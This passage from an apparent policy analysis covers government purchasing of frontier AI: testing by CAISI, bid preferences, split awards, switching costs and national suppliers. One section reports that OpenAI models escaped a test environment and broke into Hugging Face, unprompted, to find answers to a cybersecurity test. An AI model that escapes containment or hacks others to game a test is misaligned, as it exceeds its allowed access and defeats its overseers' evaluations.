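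OpenAI's next release suggests that other developers noticed. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, noted that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government agreed to a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report it cites. Government pressure therefore delayed the broad launch by nearly two weeks. Tillipman may be right about purchasing, but the government has less need to write such delays into contracts if it can get them by asking.

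### Testing for USAi

Testing by a civilian agency would probably be the easiest way to make safety count in purchasing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements that began in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, when CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support testing for GSA's USAi platform.

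If USAi showed CAISI's safety findings next to each model's price and performance, officials who aren't experts could take the findings into account. Because staff can change models on USAi fairly easily, a developer could lose orders within days of a bad result. Tillipman describes the agreement but reports no results from it, and it isn't clear whether the testing covers dangerous behaviour as well as quality.

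Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the executive order. CAISI continued testing internally. Unpublished results can still influence agencies that see them, but private customers can't copy a condition they know nothing about, and Section 508 owed much of its effect to that kind of copying.

### What buyers did after the OpenAI break-in

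OpenAI revealed on July 21, 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it had not yet released had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to do this. They were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, Spencer Fane reports.

The government purchases on the public record went ahead. Agencies could use GPT-5.6 by August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil about six weeks after the disclosure, and GSA announced OpenAI's new discount on September 10.

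The discount doesn't look like a reaction to the break-in, since the $1 offer was already about to end and Anthropic got a similar deal. A buyer that thought OpenAI had become riskier might have asked for stricter terms, but GSA presented the agreement as good news about prices. Individual offices may have paused their use or asked OpenAI hard questions in private, and would have had little reason to announce it.

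Developers seem to have thought that some business was at risk. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in early August companies were pitching ideas to the White House "to keep federal contracts flowing". If those ideas included more safety work, the prospect of losing contracts would have had some of the intended effect of a formal condition. Senators who wrote to the administration on August 3 asked how it decides to restrict a model, but not whether agencies should keep buying from a developer after an incident.

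GSA may have responded to the break-in too. Its broader right to suspend a model appeared in the first version of the clause after the break-in, and suppliers are very unlikely to have asked for it. Will's report doesn't give a reason for the change, so this is only a guess.

The clause would probably not have helped much in July even if it had been in force. GSA's tests apply to the product that an agency buys, but the July incident happened inside OpenAI and partly involved a model that no agency could buy. The seven-day rule might not have applied either, because OpenAI had not necessarily weakened any safeguard in ChatGPT. Spencer Fane's lawyers advise companies to require suppliers to tell them about escapes from test environments and other uncontrolled behaviour. An agency could ask for the same, and a developer could easily agree to it. This would also give the developer a reason to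 prevent escapes, provided that agencies were willing to act on the reports.

### Measurement, cost and time

The main objection to safety conditions is that officials can measure only some of what they want. An outside tester can judge whether a safeguard stops a known attack, as CAISI did when it checked Anthropic's new filter and called it "extraordinarily strong". It is much harder to test for behaviour that nobody has thought of, such as a model breaking into another company to cheat on a test. If a condition rewards only what officials can measure, developers may put more effort into blocking known attacks and less into looking for unknown ones.

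Compliance costs harm competition by putting smaller suppliers at a disadvantage. If the records, lawyers and audits for a set of conditions cost $500,000 a year, that equals 10% of government sales for a company with $5 million in such sales, and less than 0.1% for one with $670 million. Tillipman warned in March that the non-negotiable parts of GSA's draft would burden small and mid-sized AI companies most. In her example, a small company selling a document tool built on Claude would have been responsible for making sure that Anthropic followed the rules.

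The final clause reduces this burden. A contractor now has to make its "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and only subcontractors that handle government data take on the obligations. The strongest complaints Will reported came from Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft, so large companies evidently didn't see the rules as a useful barrier against rivals. But they can afford to comply with rules they dislike, while some small firms may stop selling to the government.

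An agency that places an order in three weeks, or has to start using a new model within a month of its release, has little time to test it. Testing models before release would solve this, because agencies could use the results on the first day. The executive order provides for up to 30 days of pre-release testing, but the tests cover only hacking ability, and an official choosing a chatbot for a housing agency would probably never see the results.

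## Which buying rules keep the market open without losing speed?

A buyer usually has to pay something now to have a choice of suppliers later. Economists have measured that cost for roads, timber and jet engines, but entering frontier AI takes far more money. Anthropic raised $30 billion in one month in early 2026. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) describes a plan for federal sites with 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. That many would cost $3 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, and the full $200 million ceiling of a 2025 Pentagon agreement would buy fewer than 7,000. A buying rule can therefore work well for choosing between existing frontier providers and still do nothing to create another one.

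### Preferences and reserved contracts

California gives small firms a 5% preference on road contracts funded entirely by the state. When officials rank the bids, they subtract 5% of the lowest large-firm bid from each small firm's bid, but they pay the winner its full bid. If the lowest large-firm bid is $1 million, a small firm can win with any bid below $1.05 million.

California gives small firms a bid preference on state-funded road projects but not on those with federal money, and *Are bid preferences benign?* (Marion, 2007) compares the two. *Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions* (Krasnokutskaya and Seim, 2011) estimates firms' costs from 697 state-funded projects and simulates the same auctions without the preference. *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) studies a stricter rule, under which the US Forest Service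 let only small firms bid for some of its timber, and simulates replacing it with a 6% subsidy for small bidders in every sale.

| Design | Effect on price | Effect on entry |
|---|---|---|
| 5% preference on California roads (Marion) | State paid 3.8% more | Fewer low-cost large firms took part |
| The same preference (Krasnokutskaya and Seim) | Cost changed by no more than 1.5% | Small firms 2 to 7 points more likely to bid, large firms 3 to 5 points less |
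| Timber sales reserved for small firms (Athey and colleagues) | Government earned about 5% less | Small bidders per sale rose from 2.6 to 4.7, large ones fell from 1.7 to none |
| 6% subsidy in all timber sales, simulated (Athey and colleagues) | Government earned 4% more than with reserved sales | Small and large firms both bid slightly more often than under the actual policy |

The two California estimates differ partly because of their methods. Marion's figure could include other differences between state and federal projects, while the smaller one depends on how well a model predicts auctions that never happened. Both studies found that the preference drove away some large firms. Marion estimated that the preference wasted 3.6% of procurement costs, but would have wasted only 0.1% if the same firms had kept bidding.

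Reserving contracts was more wasteful. It cut the total value created by a timber sale by 17%, because the mills that could make the best use of the wood were not allowed to bid. The government also lost 5% of its revenue, and would have lost 30% if only the usual number of small firms had bid.

These results depend on how far behind the favoured firms are. California's small firms could often do the work as cheaply as large ones. On projects where they couldn't, Krasnokutskaya and Seim found that the state would have paid least by favouring large firms so strongly that small ones stopped bidding. Frontier AI looks much more like those projects, because a small company can't train a comparable model for only 5% more than a large one.

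A preference can save the buyer money in one situation, when it draws in weak bidders who would otherwise stay out. Athey and colleagues give an example of a timber sale with one strong bidder and two weak ones, where each bidder must spend 75 cents to find out what the timber is worth. The weak firms stay out, so the strong one wins at a price of zero. If the seller excludes the strong firm, both weak ones enter and the expected price is $3.33. If the seller lets a weak firm win with a bid at least a third as high as the strong firm's, all three enter and the expected price is $8.33.

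An entrenched incumbent resembles the strong bidder. In the two-year price example, an agency with a $150 switching cost pays almost $350 at renewal for a service that costs $200 to provide. Suppose officials announced that they would take $75 off any rival's bid when comparing it with the incumbent's. A rival's $200 bid would then count as $125, or $275 with the switching cost, so the incumbent could charge no more than that. The discount lowers the renewal price only if officials really would switch, and bear the $150 cost, when the incumbent asked for more. It also saves money overall only if rivals couldn't compete for the first year. If they could, suppliers would expect less profit from the renewal and charge more at the start.

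A preference like this adds almost no time to a contest that an agency is already running. But it requires a contest, and much of the speed of fast-track purchasing comes from ordering on existing contracts. The preference is also too small to finance a frontier model, since 5% of a $200 million contract is $10 million, or the price of about 330 of the chips in the example above. It could still lead an agency to choose another existing provider, which may be enough.

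GSA has started to bring smaller sellers into OneGov but has not reserved anything for them. Its first direct contract with a small business went to (US)AI, the Maryland computing company, in October 2026. Konkel reports that the contract offers discounts on software licences and pilots until September 30, 2028. In July, GSA announced a similar deal with CORAS, with savings of up to 80% on an AI agent that turns plain-language requests into work products for officials. CORAS says the agent's platform meets FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's Levels 5 and 6.

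These deals add companies that sell tools, a market small firms can enter. Selling without a reseller may also let a company keep more of each sale. But a deep discount is an odd way to help a small business, which has less money than Google to spend on winning customers. And if GSA mostly picks companies that have already paid for security approvals, it will miss those for which approval is the main obstacle.

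### Splitting orders between suppliers

In the early 1980s the US Air Force ended Pratt & Whitney's monopoly on engines for the F-15 and F-16 fighters by dividing its orders between suppliers. Pratt & Whitney's engines wore out quickly, and some stalled in flight. According to an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* (2025), after the Navy cancelled its own engines, the Air Force had to renegotiate with a single supplier and paid $522 million extra. Congress later provided $82.5 million to help General Electric (GE) develop an alternative, and officials added $33 million from a Navy engine project.

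In February 1984 the Air Force gave GE 75% of the next year's fighter engine order and Pratt & Whitney the rest. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that the split cost more than giving the whole order to either company. The Air Force accepted the extra cost because it expected savings in later years, more responsive suppliers and protection against a breakdown in production. The two companies competed for shares again each year. GE's share fell to 54% in the second year and 36% by 1990, as Pratt & Whitney lowered its prices and improved its service.

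GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) cites Air Force data showing that, in the first four years, competition saved nearly 30% on buying the engines, about 16% on running them, and 21% overall. These savings are measured against the programme's own forecast, so a forecast that was too high would exaggerate them. The Air Force had predicted savings of $3 billion over 20 years, and the journal article says it is hard to tell whether it achieved them. Quality is less disputed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (2009) argues that the main goal was a more reliable engine, and that the Air Force got one.

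Agencies have reason to be careful with split orders. In theory, suppliers can end up with high prices without ever talking to each other, as Anton and Yao (1989) showed in *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation*. Suppose it would cost each of two suppliers $100 million to serve a whole agency or $45 million to serve half of it. In an all-or-nothing contest, they would undercut each other until the price reached $100 million. If they can also bid for half, each might ask $55 million for half and $110 million for everything. The agency would then pay $110 million for work that costs the suppliers $90 million. Neither supplier would gain by cutting its price to win everything, because it would earn slightly less than the $10 million it already earns from its half.

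Anton and Yao (1992) point out in *Coordination in split award auctions* that a supplier can also block a split by asking a very high price for its half, so both suppliers have to settle on prices the other will accept. Their 1989 paper still finds that a buyer may prefer to split if this gives suppliers more reason to invest beforehand. The Air Force reduced the danger by holding a new contest every year and changing the shares, so neither company could count on keeping half.

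Each AI supplier needs its own approvals and training, so serving half an agency may cost more than half as much as serving all of it. If so, suppliers may never offer an attractive split. *Split-award procurement auctions with uncertain scale economies* (2009) found that in its model a split happens only when it is the cheapest arrangement, and that single awards happen too often. Officials who want a second supplier for later competition will therefore probably have to require one.

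Analysts disagreed about whether a second type of engine for the F-35 fighter was worth paying for. GAO estimated that splitting the orders 70/30 between two companies would add $3.6 billion to a programme that would otherwise cost $53.4 billion, while an even split would add $4.5 billion. The even split would cost more because each factory would make fewer engines and its workers would learn more slowly.

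| Who estimated it | Savings needed to break even |
|---|---|
| GAO (2007) | 10.3% to 12.3% |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, if companies competed for engines and maintenance | About 18% |
| The Pentagon's own cost analysts | 25% |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, if companies competed only for the engines | 40% |

The last two figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine. The gap between 18% and 40% is the most useful part for AI because it depends on whether suppliers also compete for the later work. A contest for chatbot licences would save little if one company then got all the integration work without competition. The Pentagon cancelled the second F-35 engine in 2011, so nobody could check the estimates.

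Waiting for a second supplier also takes time. In 2020 the Air Force wanted to buy GE engines for a new version of the F-15 without a competition, warning that a competition would cause a delay of two to three years, according to Aviation Week's *Possible New 'Engine War' Recasts Pratt As Champion Of Competition*. Pratt & Whitney, now the outsider, protested. The Air Force later chose GE's engine over Pratt & Whitney's for a $1.6 billion contract, Inside Defense reported.

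For frontier AI, a second supplier already exists, so an agency can skip the most expensive part of second sourcing. It could sign agreements with two or three providers and cap any one provider's share of the work, at 60% for example. Orders would stay fast because the contracts and approvals would already be in place. The agency would pay for some duplicate training and would sometimes use the model it likes less. If that model were 5% less useful, giving it 40% of the work would lose about 2% of the total value, which is small next to the savings the Air Force reported. A guaranteed share would also slightly weaken the incentive to race.

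Paying for a new frontier developer is harder to justify. If a government spent $5 billion on one and competition then saved it 12% on AI, it would need to buy nearly $42 billion of AI to recover the money. At the rate Brookings counted, $7.2 billion in 30 months, that would take more than 14 years, and most of that $7.2 billion didn't go to model makers. The engines were also an easier case. Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, attribute the engines' success partly to low technological risk, since both companies made small changes to existing designs. A government that paid for a new frontier developer could easily end up with a model that is a year out of date.

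### Making it cheaper to leave

Agencies can get some of the benefit of a second supplier just by making it easier to switch to one. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memo M-25-22 from the White House budget office (OMB), contains the main federal rules on this. It tells officials to use product tests to look for anything that would make the supplier hard to leave. Under the memo, contracts should spell out who owns what, keep the parts needed to run the system available for as long as the agency needs them, and ban suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. A summary on the legal news site JD Supra also lists terms on transferring knowledge, moving data and models, and making licences and prices clear.

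These terms cost little time, because GSA or an agency can write them once and reuse them. But the memo has large gaps:

- It applies to solicitations issued at least 180 days after April 3, 2025, which means from September 30. GSA announced its $1 offers for ChatGPT and Claude that August, so the offers that got agencies started came before the rules. The memo does cover later options to extend an existing contract.
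- It exempts AI that is part of a national security system, which probably excludes the Pentagon's classified agreements.
- It also exempts common commercial products with AI inside them, such as a word processor. An assistant bundled with office software could fall under this exemption if staff mainly use the software for other things, and bundling is one of the likelier ways for an incumbent to win.

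Many of the terms are also recommendations. Nobody seems to have published how many AI contracts include them or how many agencies have used them to leave a contract.

The most direct solution is for the supplier to commit to a renewal price. GSA could have asked for second-year prices before it accepted the first $1 offer, and this would not have slowed the purchase, because GSA negotiates once for every agency. It would probably have lost the $1 price, since a supplier that can't raise its price later has little reason to start so low. In the two-year example, the agency pays $380 in today's money either way, but officials would not have had such a large discount to announce. OpenAI's current deal fixes only the size of the discount, not the price.

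An agency that switches models can copy its instructions across in minutes, but wording that staff have tuned to one model may work worse on another. It would be more useful to keep test cases from the agency's real work, with correct answers. Officials could then test a new model in a few days and see which tasks it would get wrong. Building the tests takes skilled staff, which many agencies lack.

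A common interface lets an agency change the model while staff keep the same tool, as the Food and Drug Administration did when it moved its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini. But whoever runs the interface has power over which models people see. Eyre suggests requiring suppliers that own more than one layer of the technology to treat other companies' products the same as their own. He thinks many suppliers would agree, because they already deny favouring themselves. The rule matters most when the company providing the interface also sells a model.

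Open models go further, because an agency that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the developer does next, and can move it to a different hosting company. GSA has a deal with Meta for access to its open models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026). But a developer earns little from a customer that runs the model on its own computers, so these purchases can't pay for training the next model, and the agency depends on someone else to keep funding new models.

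None of these measures requires the government to pay for any developer's model training. They work at frontier scale as long as private customers support several competing developers, and they would do nothing if only one were left.

### Preferring a domestic supplier

Some governments want a domestic supplier for reasons that have little to do with price, such as the risk that another country could cut off access. In the United States, OMB's memo makes it policy to use as much American-made AI as the law allows, and Krasnokutskaya and Seim mention a 50% penalty on foreign bids for defence contracts. A foreign developer therefore has trouble competing in the US, the largest government market, however good its model is.

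France and Canada have each backed a national developer. The French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company, in January 2026. In December 2024, the Canadian government committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses, pay for computing power. In August 2025, it signed a memorandum with Cohere about using the company's products in the public service.

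Canada's funding is more like the Air Force's support for GE than a purchase, because it pays for capacity before there is anything to buy. It totals about US$170 million, enough for fewer than 6,000 chips at the assumed price. That can help a company make good specialised models, but it is far too little to keep one at the frontier. Mistral has much more private money, including €1.7 billion raised in September 2025, but Anthropic raised about 15 times that amount in one month.

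A domestic preference adds a competitor only if the company could also win customers who have a free choice; otherwise it creates a protected incumbent. Both companies have private customers, which is a good sign. France also has some protection against lock-in, because another company could host the many models whose weights Mistral has published. The more important test will come when the first agreements expire. If the ministry invites other bidders and Mistral wins again, the agreement will have helped build a real alternative. If officials renew without a contest because no other French company qualifies, they will have the same problem as an American agency with a single approved chatbot, and perhaps a weaker model.

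Britain has signed agreements with US developers instead. Its 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are not binding and don't commit it to buy anything. This avoids paying extra for a domestic model, and having more than one partner limits its dependence on either. But it adds no new developer, and the companies that helped plan a government's use of AI may be the first its officials think of when they buy.

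The European Commission said in April 2025 that it would propose a Cloud and AI Development Act and a common policy for public purchases of cloud services. The evidence from timber suggests that such a policy would cost much less if it gave European suppliers a limited advantage than if it excluded all others. Even a modest preference might matter more across 27 countries than in one, because the combined orders would be larger. But the preference would have to bring a developer billions of euros a year to pay for frontier training, and public buyers would probably have to use European models for much of their work, even where better models were available.
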